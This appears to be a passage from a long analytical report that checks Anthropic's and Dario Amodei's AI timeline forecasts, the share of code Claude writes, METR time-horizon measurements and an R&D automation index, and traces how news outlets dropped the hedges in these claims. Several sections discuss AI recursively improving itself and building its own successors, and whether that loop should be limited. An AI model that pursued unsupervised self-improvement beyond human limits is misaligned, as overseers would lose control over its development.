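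He reasons that a country of geniuses should be able to carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote work of any laboratory or company in most scientific fields. Finally, it should be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

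If AIs obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he considers the prediction clearly false. This test is generous because he reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year but allows six, and because one success out of three is enough to avoid the verdict. Avoiding it would not mean the prediction had come true. For example, if AIs could run AI research by themselves in June 2027 but still failed at most office jobs, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor fulfilled.

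The test also depends on who can see the evidence. Greenblatt expects the question about AI research to be the easiest to settle, at least for people at AI companies. The other two could take longer because an AI needs time to learn what a particular job requires. Anthropic didn't predict a public release, so the system could exist for a while without outsiders knowing, though Greenblatt expects strong public evidence soon after.

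Anthropic gave no probability. Greenblatt points out that "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, while "could" sounds like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He infers about 80% from the unhedged sentence about the current administration, but that estimate covers the period to January 2029. For early 2027, his working guess is that the company meant about 50%.

Greenblatt's own estimate was 6%. The main reason was METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AIs complete half of the time, a trend that a later section follows through 2026. In late 2025 the trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt guessed that the equivalent length for real engineering inside an AI company would be half that, or one working day. AIs at that level would still be far from automating all engineering, because the last weaknesses may be the hardest to remove. He thought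 getting from automated engineering to powerful AI could take another one to four years.

Greenblatt argues that faster engineers would speed up AI progress by much less than their own speedup, because research also needs other things, such as computing power for experiments. He estimates that engineers who were effectively ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. This is his reply to the objection that past trends are too slow a guide because AI will speed up its own development. He is more sympathetic to a second objection, which extrapolates from experience rather than from a benchmark. Eighteen months before he wrote, AIs could barely do any software work on their own, and they had since become fairly good at it, so one might reasonably expect automated engineering after another eighteen months. This persuaded him to widen his uncertainty, but he still thought powerful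 AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if AIs had automated engineering by the end of 2026.

### The milestones for 2026

Anthropic had said little about what 2026 should look like if its date was right, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025 (described in a later section). By his reading, the scenario reaches powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that reality in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, at its June 2025 stage, which left 27 months of events before powerful AI. Anthropic's date allowed only 17 months, so he fitted the remaining events into about 60% of the time.

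| Date | What Greenblatt thought Anthropic's date would require |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Research engineers 1.3 times faster; AIs complete most tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times faster; AIs complete most tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times faster; AIs complete most tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | Engineers about 5 times faster; AIs complete most tasks of many months |
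| December 2026 | AIs do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AIs do virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

The numbers in this table are Greenblatt's, and Anthropic never endorsed them. The company could reject the table and say it had expected a breakthrough rather than steady acceleration. Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 roughly matched the table's March 2026 row, with engineers about 1.75 times faster and AIs typically finishing tasks of nearly a day.

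OpenAI's internal figures, given in the previous section, are a useful public check. They are probably not far off for Anthropic, because Mowshowitz's *AI #195* puts OpenAI's newest large model level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index of ability and three points behind on another. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help. The table required AIs to complete most tasks of many months a few weeks earlier, so actual progress was far behind it. Greenblatt's examples for June included AIs usually succeeding at writing efficient, production-ready software to run a given model on a different company's chips. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve its models.

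Greenblatt's own forecast for December looks slightly too high on this measure, since 35% is well short of most day-long tasks. But the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose by 22 points between March and October. The same rise over the next seven months would bring it to 57% by May 2027, close to his forecast that AIs would finish a full day's work more often than not by early 2027. The measures don't match exactly, because he meant randomly chosen engineering tasks, while OpenAI counted whatever its researchers handed over.

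ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing AI at twice last year's pace, close to METR's estimate of 1.9 times. If AI accounts for about 80% of that speed-up, as METR estimated, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, engineers would have to be effectively ten times faster to produce that speed-up, which is beyond the September row of his table and far beyond his forecast.

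Agents that fail at two-thirds of day-long tasks are unlikely to have made engineers ten times faster. The rule of thumb may be wrong, for example because AI helps researchers choose and analyse experiments as well as write code, or METR's estimate may be too high. At the bottom of its range, 1.5 times, AI would account for a speed-up of only 40%. Until someone resolves this, the autonomy figures fit Greenblatt's forecast better than the Anthropic timeline he constructed, and the figure for pace suggests that he underestimated how much imperfect AI would help. He had considered a similar case in advance. If progress turned out faster than he expected but slower than in the table, he would move his own dates earlier, while Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

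In Greenblatt's description of March 2026, people also write very little code by hand. That seems to have come true at Anthropic by September, when Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026). Such a share is weak evidence of how much work AI can do by itself, as the next section explains.

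### How the date moved in 2026

Amodei has restated his view at least twice since the web post. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only a year or two away, though it might also be "considerably further out". He assumed "a decent chance" that it would come within one to two years and a very strong chance that it would come within the next few. This is a forecast with two rough probabilities and two time frames, and it is closer to his 2024 essay than to his company's web post.

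Amodei introduced the statement with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", which obscures a change in the date. The 2024 essay named 2026, which was then one to two years away. The same interval counted from January 2026 ends between January 2027 and January 2028.

Reporters again made the claim firmer. Fortune (2026) wrote that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and called this perhaps Amodei's most explicit prediction yet. Amodei had written almost the opposite of "will", and Anthropic's sentence from March 2025 was more explicit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) turned the decent chance into a "strong belief" about the next year or two. In December 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* made the opposite mistake, taking the 2024 essay to suggest that "we weren't anywhere near" artificial general intelligence. The quotation,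 that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", concerns how quickly powerful AI could change the world once it existed, not when it would arrive.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that "we are likely to get" powerful AI if AI's scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power, "continue for only a year or two longer". Taken literally, that means between June 2027 and June 2028. This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 essay, because a date that was then only possible is now likely if the trend holds. It is weaker and later than the claim in the web post, since most or all of the new window falls after early 2027.

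Anthropic doesn't appear to have withdrawn or corrected the March 2025 sentence, so readers have to compare documents to work out the change. A short note on the old web post would be enough to explain that the essay never contained the date and that Amodei's later estimates run into 2028.

By autumn 2026, public debate had shifted from when AI would build its successors to whether it should be allowed to. On 25 November, according to Tahiti Infos, Amodei conceded that it may be necessary to limit recursive self-improvement and that letting Claude do it alone would not be safe. He didn't say where the limit should be. This matters for the early 2027 date because Greenblatt thought that powerful AI by then would very likely require some such loop. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan and claiming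 that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. CBS News' October article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* states that AI doesn't yet have this capability.

### What July 2027 could settle

At the start of December 2026, no version of the claim has yet been shown to be false. Greenblatt's deadline is seven months away, and the period Anthropic named won't end for months. But the evidence makes the web post's date look unlikely. Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines seriously, wrote in November that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, and also might not. Even if they do arrive within a year, it could be after July 2027.

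Of the three texts, only the web post can be proved wrong in 2027, because its window closes that year. In the essay, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The submission's "could emerge" is also hedged, but its sentence about the current administration can be proved wrong in January 2029. A journalist who writes the headline "Amodei's 2027 prediction fails" in July 2027 would therefore be blaming him for a sentence that his company attributed to him.

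Anthropic never gave a probability for its forecast, and how much a miss would prove depends on that number. If the company meant 50% and Greenblatt 6%, a miss had a probability of 0.5 on its view and 0.94 on his, so it would favour him by only about 1.9 to 1. That would move an undecided reader to about 65% on his view. If "we expect" meant 80%, a miss would favour him by 4.7 to 1, and if it meant 25%, by 1.25 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. Success would be much stronger evidence, favouring Anthropic by more than 8 to 1 if it meant 50%, because Greenblatt thought success so improbable. He makes a similar point, writing that nobody should change their mind too much over one failed 50% forecast, but that the people who made it should admit the failure.

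A slowdown could make Anthropic's expectation harder to judge. ABC News notes that Amodei has called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, though Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't do so alone. If the companies did slow down together, Anthropic could point to the condition about current research trajectories in its submission, which it wrote beforehand. The web post has no such condition.

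## Predictions and reports of how much code AI writes

Four days after Anthropic sent its recommendations to the White House, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months. That period ended in September 2025, so readers can check the prediction, but the result depends on which code he meant. Companies have since reported how much of their own code AI writes, and it is similarly unclear which code their figures cover.

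### What Amodei said

On 10 March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, whose president asked him what AI would do to jobs. According to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said the world was not far from one where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". For twelve months ahead he said only that "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all the code.

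The first statement is a forecast that expired on 10 September 2025. The second describes only a possibility, so no outcome by March 2026 could have proved it wrong. Amodei gave no probability for either, although a few minutes earlier he had said he was "70 or 80 percent" confident that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive within two to four years.

He also said that programmers would still have to specify what the app was for and the main design decisions, make the new code work with other people's code, and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive while such tasks remained, but he expected it to take over those tasks eventually. The forecast was therefore about who would write the code and did not imply that 90% of programmers would lose their jobs in 2025.

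The Information, a technology news outlet, asked that autumn how the prediction had held up, and gave the claim as 90% of "all code". Amodei had said "the code", which could mean all code, code at companies like his, or Anthropic's own. According to Ryan Greenblatt's October 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, people often left "may" out of the twelve-month statement. Leaving it out turns a possibility into a second, much bolder forecast.

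### Was it true?

If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was wrong. The Information asked Claude, which Anthropic makes, and Claude gave him an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of production code, the code that customers use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but no plausible correction would raise 40% to 90%. Developers' own reports were lower still. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a survey by the software firm BairesDev in which about half of the developers said that AI had assisted with 10% to 50% of their code.

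Some groups of programmers had already passed 90%. The same article quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that AI tools had written at least 95% of the code at roughly a quarter of its Winter 2025 start-ups. New companies with no old code to maintain are about the easiest case for AI, so this is weak evidence for the worldwide reading.

Greenblatt considered only code at Anthropic, which he thought was the most charitable reading of the forecast, and still concluded that the forecast had probably failed. Seven months after Amodei spoke, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into shared code that other staff use or that the company might release. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. If one also counts every script that somebody found useful and ran once, he thought AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%,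 which would make the forecast roughly true. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check his numbers.

He left out code that models write during their own training. A model in training can produce huge amounts of practice code that no programmer would otherwise have written, so counting all of it could raise the share to 90% without AI having taken over any programmer's work.

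Amodei claimed that his prediction had come true. In September 2025 he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and that people had thought the prediction false because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. But 70% would have fallen short of the prediction regardless of layoffs. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams" and said it was not uniform. Articles then reported the 90% figure for the whole company, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East did in its headline. Greenblatt doesn't blame the journalists, because Amodei had made the false statement first and never clearly withdrew it.

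Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. He took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months and a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six. He thinks that if he had written down his own forecast, it would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. One bit means the outcome was twice as likely under one forecast as under the other, so the miss is modest evidence. He was more worried that Amodei hadn't admitted the miss, because Anthropic might not admit it either if its expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 turns out to be wrong.

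The merged-code reading came true later. Anthropic reported more than 80% for May 2026, and its prospectus gives more than 90% by September. Since the May figure is a minimum, Anthropic may have passed 90% at any time from about then to September, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. Amodei had predicted it within six months. Greenblatt had guessed nine to fifteen, so he was closer, but he may also have been slightly too optimistic. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI in general had progressed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". This forecast missed by about that much, which is a large error for a six-month forecast, though it would be small for one covering a decade.

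### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines Claude's share of code in a footnote as the lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, divided by all lines merged to production. On this measure, the share rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, to more than 80% in May 2026.

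Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the denominator includes code that other software generated automatically. If Claude wrote 820 of 1,000 merged lines, another program generated 100 and people typed 80, Claude's share would be 82%, or 91% without the automatically generated lines. The footnote also explains that the figure of 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have quoted includes scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had asked in October for a number with this kind of definition, in an official document instead of an interview.

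Few readers will have seen the footnote. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, uses the leaders' figure. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, uses the company's minimum but omits "more than" and "merged". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* gives 80% as the share of the code that Anthropic "generates", which would include code the company throws away.

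The Council's article misreports a second figure. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The Council wrote that Claude "could run its operating code fifty-two times faster" than eleven months before. The code in the test is not the code Claude runs on, and the 52-fold speedup is relative to the starting code. Relative to Claude Opus 4's result, the speedup was about 17-fold.

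In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google has since reported shares of 50% and then 75%. Outsiders can't tell from the rise whether Google is producing more code or its engineers are typing less. If engineers typed as many lines as before, a rise from 25% to 75% means that the total amount of new code tripled, leaving the company with far more to review and maintain. If the total stayed the same, engineers typed a third as much and have more time for other work.

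Anthropic also published how much code its engineers merge, which helps in interpreting Claude's share. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, the remaining fifth was 1.6 times the 2024 daily amount. It's hard to believe that engineers who mostly direct Claude were typing 60% more than before. More likely, much of that fifth was automatically generated code or Claude's work that the tracking missed, in which case Claude's true share was well above 80%.

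The denominator can also grow very quickly. According to Anthropic, programmers made about a billion commits (saved batches of changes) in 2025 on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored, and by mid-2026 GitHub was receiving 275 million a week. People committing at the 2025 rate would account for only about 7% of that weekly total. This doesn't prove that AI wrote the other 93%, because a commit can contain one line or ten thousand, and a simple script can make thousands of commits a day. But AI's share can pass 90% because the total has grown so much, even if people write as much code as ever.

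### Eight times the code

Anthropic says that its figure of "eight times the code" almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code would not have existed without AI. Greenblatt attributes the gap between AI's share of code and its effect on productivity to people using AI to produce large amounts of low-value code with little effort, which raises AI's share much more than it raises useful output. In autumn 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged, its employees estimated that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, according to a company report cited by Redwood Research.

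Thomas Kwa (July 2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert lines of code into research output. He used a standard production function from economics, in which output is the amount of code raised to the power β, times everything else a researcher produces raised to the power 1 − β. β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

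The result depends little on how far coding can replace other research work. For example, a researcher could run ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Kwa varied this widely, and the result stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9. If coding could not replace other work at all, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. So either coding is replacing some other work, or many of the extra lines are worth less than the old ones.

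The main uncertainty is how useful the extra lines are. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.6. If Claude pads its code that much, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw a project's dependencies and completely redoing a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Researchers may also be coding more because it has become fun.

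Kwa guesses that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. He warns that others at METR disagree and that his mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person. The figure covers only people's work. Under a formula Kwa takes from Greenblatt, which also accounts for computing power, that gain would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. In April, Anthropic had called its own acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling.

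METR's November estimate for Anthropic, described earlier, also implies a factor of about 1.7 for AI alone. The match with Kwa's number is partly luck. According to Globaia, a website that summarized the findings, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks, several months later. Even the top of METR's range, about three times the earlier pace, is far below a factor of eight.

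Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help rival developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

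A new randomized trial would be better evidence than any of these estimates, but METR has found it hard to run one because developers no longer want to work without AI. Developers' own impressions of how much AI speeds them up are a poor substitute. In the 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That result is old, and Kwa thinks inexperience with the tools explains part of it. It is still a reason to discount the 4-fold gain in output that the median respondent reported in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic itself considers that figure somewhat too high.

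### What "leads" means

By September 2026 Anthropic was using a broader measure than lines of code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. By that measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Since 26% was at AL4, at least 64% was at AL3, so people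 were still directing Claude closely in most of Anthropic's research.

"Carries out" would have been more accurate than "leads", because the person who leads a project usually decides where it is going. At AL4 a human decides that, writes the prompt and supervises, while Claude does most of the work in between.

Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages, to produce the ratings. It notes that its own models rated how much of the work its models had led. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The records could mislead a human rater too. A researcher who writes "Claude fixed the training bug overnight" may not mention the two hours she spent telling it where to look. Anthropic could test the ratings by having people who know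 the work rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

News reports of the index also leave out its unit, and a share of tasks can differ greatly from a share of hours. If Claude leads 26 out of 100 tasks that would each take a person two hours, and the other 74 would take ten hours each, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 7% of the hours. A cutoff can also exaggerate the speed of change. If a large share of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised much of it to AL4 by August.

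Anthropic's figures depend heavily on which tasks are counted. *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, again with a Claude model as the judge. Three months later, the index put only 26% of the work at "leads". Both figures can be right, because the first covers only tasks that staff chose to give Claude, and the second covers research and development as a whole. The same post reports that the best Claude model proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of 129 cases, which Anthropic had picked because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

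*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several other measures that would not need an AI to read staff messages. One is the capital share of research spending, roughly the part of the budget that goes to computers and equipment instead of people. That share should rise as AI replaces researchers, and an auditor could check it in the accounts. It would also rise if a company bought more chips, so it could not replace the index. METR's November findings are a partial check on the index. As Globaia summarizes them, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. That fits an index with most of the work at AL3 and nothing at AL5.

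Headline writers handled "leads" differently. Engadget put the word in quotation marks in the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, which signals to readers that the term is Anthropic's. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, published two versions of the story within hours of each other. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, uses "drives", which makes Claude sound even more like the one choosing the direction. Raj's *AI is now building AI* has the most dramatic headline, but the article defines AL4 and states that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

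Ghaffary's text has a more serious error. She wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of the research and "also collaborates with staffers for about 90% of their work", but in the index, the 90% already includes the 26%. A reader who treats them as separate categories will get a total of 116%.

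## Anthropic's trend projection in "When AI builds itself"

"When AI builds itself", the June 2026 post that put Claude's share of merged code above 80%, also projected a trend into 2027. The length of tasks that AI models could complete had been doubling "roughly every four months", up from a previous rate of once every seven months. "If this trend holds", Anthropic wrote, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year". The post continued, "In 2027, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks."

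Anthropic hedged both sentences. "If this trend holds" makes the claim about 2026 a conditional projection. "Could" weakens it further, because the tasks might stay out of range even if the trend holds. "Come into range" has no success rate attached, and "days" could mean two days or twenty. The 2027 sentence also has a "could", and "in 2027" could mean any month of that year.

The condition almost certainly covers both sentences, although the 2027 sentence has no "if". People often state a condition once and let it carry over, as in "If it rains, we could stay in. We could play cards", where the card game also depends on rain. Anthropic also gave no reason other than the trend for expecting tasks lasting weeks in 2027. Read alone, the 2027 sentence is an unconditional but weak statement about what might exist that year, so anyone who quotes only that sentence should restore the condition.

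### Did Anthropic expect the trend to hold?

A projection becomes a forecast when its author considers the assumption behind it realistic. Anthropic's post describes three possible futures, which show how realistic the company considered the assumption behind its projection.

In one future the post describes, curves that look exponential flatten, perhaps because more computing power and data can't produce the judgment of a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic included this future "for completeness" but added that "we don't believe it's likely", since every ability it could measure had so far followed the same curve. In another, AI does much of the work of developing AI while people set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thought the world was "likely heading into this scenario". In the most extreme future, AI systems design their own successors,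 and the supply of computing power determines the pace. Anthropic called that "plausible" but gave no date, and a timeline in the post marks it "20XX?".

Anthropic therefore did expect the trend to continue, and can fairly be judged partly on whether it does. But in the future it considered likely, longer tasks might not speed up research as much. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. If AI does 90% of a project ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the project takes 19% of the original time, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise that above ten. Anthropic wrote that human review of code had already become such a bottleneck.

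The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* correctly reports which future Anthropic judged most likely. It also quotes Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, who thinks recursive self-improvement will be "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". But Anthropic's post contains no estimate of how long recursive self-improvement will take. Its only dates are for when AI will be able to do tasks that take days and weeks.

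### What METR's 12 hours means

The task lengths come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks, has the model attempt each one several times, and fits a curve to the results. In the notation that METR (2026) explained in March, the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

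> 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, *h* was 11 hours and 59 minutes, which Anthropic's post gives as "12-hour tasks". Anthropic had introduced the trend as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete", but few people would call a model reliable if it fails half the time. If "reliably" means four times out of five, the relevant figure is the model's 80% horizon, which METR's March analysis implies was only a little over one hour.

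Anthropic did disclose this in a footnote, noting that METR's key measure uses 50% reliability, "though the trendline looks the same at 80% reliability". METR agrees that the two trends are very similar. The footnote is right about the speed of growth, but it omits that the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long as the 50% one. The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it sounds, since METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve.

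However, an agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks the agent always completed could rely on it for those.

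The measure also covers a narrow range of work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Anthropic referred to "software tasks" when it described an early Claude model, but in its projection it wrote only "tasks".

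METR's human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time, so a 12-hour task in METR's suite would probably take an experienced employee who knows the code less than 12 hours.

Nearly four weeks before Anthropic published the post, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The January version of the suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It later found that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. No task was longer than 30 hours, so METR could not use the suite to test a claim about tasks that take weeks. Anthropic mentioned the limit further down in the post, reporting that Claude Mythos Preview could manage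 "at least" 16 hours and was at the upper end of what METR could measure.

### Doubling from 12 hours

The horizons are measured in hours of human work, so a working day is 8 hours and a working week is 40. This table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and compares the two doubling times in Anthropic's post.

| Date | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
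| December 2026 | 68 hours (8.5 days) | 32 hours (4 days) |
| February 2027 | 96 hours (2.4 weeks) | 39 hours (about 1 week) |
| December 2027 | 543 hours (13.6 weeks) | 106 hours (2.7 weeks) |

The claim about 2026 doesn't depend on the faster rate, since both columns reach several days by December. It was hardly a prediction, because METR had already measured 16 hours, or two working days, for Mythos Preview.

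The horizon passes two weeks at the start of January 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in September 2027 if it doubles every seven. If "weeks" means at least four, the horizon gets there in about May 2027 at the faster rate and in the spring of 2028 at the slower one. Anthropic's sentence about 2027 could come true at either rate, because "weeks" can mean as few as two.

The projection also depends on the starting point. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of a few optimisation tasks on which the model did especially well. Three doublings from the lower figure give 57 hours in February 2027, or 1.4 working weeks. Using 80% success makes a much larger difference. That horizon starts at 1.1 hours, so doubling every four months gives about 50 hours in December 2027, just over one working week, and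 doubling every seven months gives about 10 hours. Even at the faster rate, the 80% horizon would not reach two working weeks until 2028.

Anthropic's choice of a four-month doubling time is reasonable. In January METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's figure is closest to the 131-day estimate, though its own examples would have supported a shorter doubling time. Growth from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later is 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

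However, some of those doublings may have been easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claude crossed that easy stretch in the first year of Anthropic's examples. In the second year it went from about an hour and a half to 12 hours, which is three doublings in twelve months, exactly the rate Anthropic used. (METR's January table gives 60 minutes for the earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which would make growth slightly faster.)

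### A summary without the "if"

A summary of the post on the website Summarised Essays shows how quickly such a passage can lose its qualifications.

| Anthropic's post | The summary |
|---|---|
| "If this trend holds" | "At current acceleration" |
| tasks of days "could come into range this year" | tasks of days "are expected within this year" |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: tasks of about an hour and a half | "Sonnet 4 (2025)": about 90 minutes |
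| Opus 4.6: tasks that take people 12 hours | "~12 hours of continuous autonomous operation" |
| AI that builds its successors: "20XX?" | "fastest plausible timeline is 2027–2028" |

"At current acceleration" could still mean "if the current pace continues", but it reads as if the pace were a fact. Replacing "could" with "expected" turns the projection into a forecast that can fail in December 2026, and the summary doesn't identify who expects it. Anyone who redoes the calculation with the wrong model name will get a doubling time of about three months instead of four. Sonnet 4 came out about three months after Sonnet 3.7, so the same growth appears to have taken less time.

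The change to "continuous autonomous operation" confuses the difficulty of a task with the time the AI spends on it. METR states on its website that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that is four times faster would need three hours for a task that takes a person 12, and a manager couldn't tell from its horizon whether it could safely run overnight.

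The last row is the most damaging, because Anthropic never published such an estimate. If no AI is building its successors by the end of 2028, someone who trusted the summary will conclude that Anthropic's estimate was wrong.

Oracore's *Anthropic's own data says AI is already building AI* made a smaller change. It says that "if that curve holds", work lasting days "enters range this year and weeks-long work in 2027". It drops both instances of "could" but keeps the condition, which now explicitly covers both years. This paraphrase is better because a reader can still check whether the curve held.

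Two established outlets left out the projection, the only claim in the post with a date and a unit, and so avoided errors about days and weeks. They reported the vaguer claim about self-improvement instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, written for Fortune, kept Anthropic's statement that self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The headline added that Anthropic "urges a global pause on development". Anthropic had written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", and Nolan explains that several leading companies would have to stop together. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) has "could" in the headline, but its first sentence states that AI "soon" will "be able to advance itself without human involvement".

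### Measurements since June

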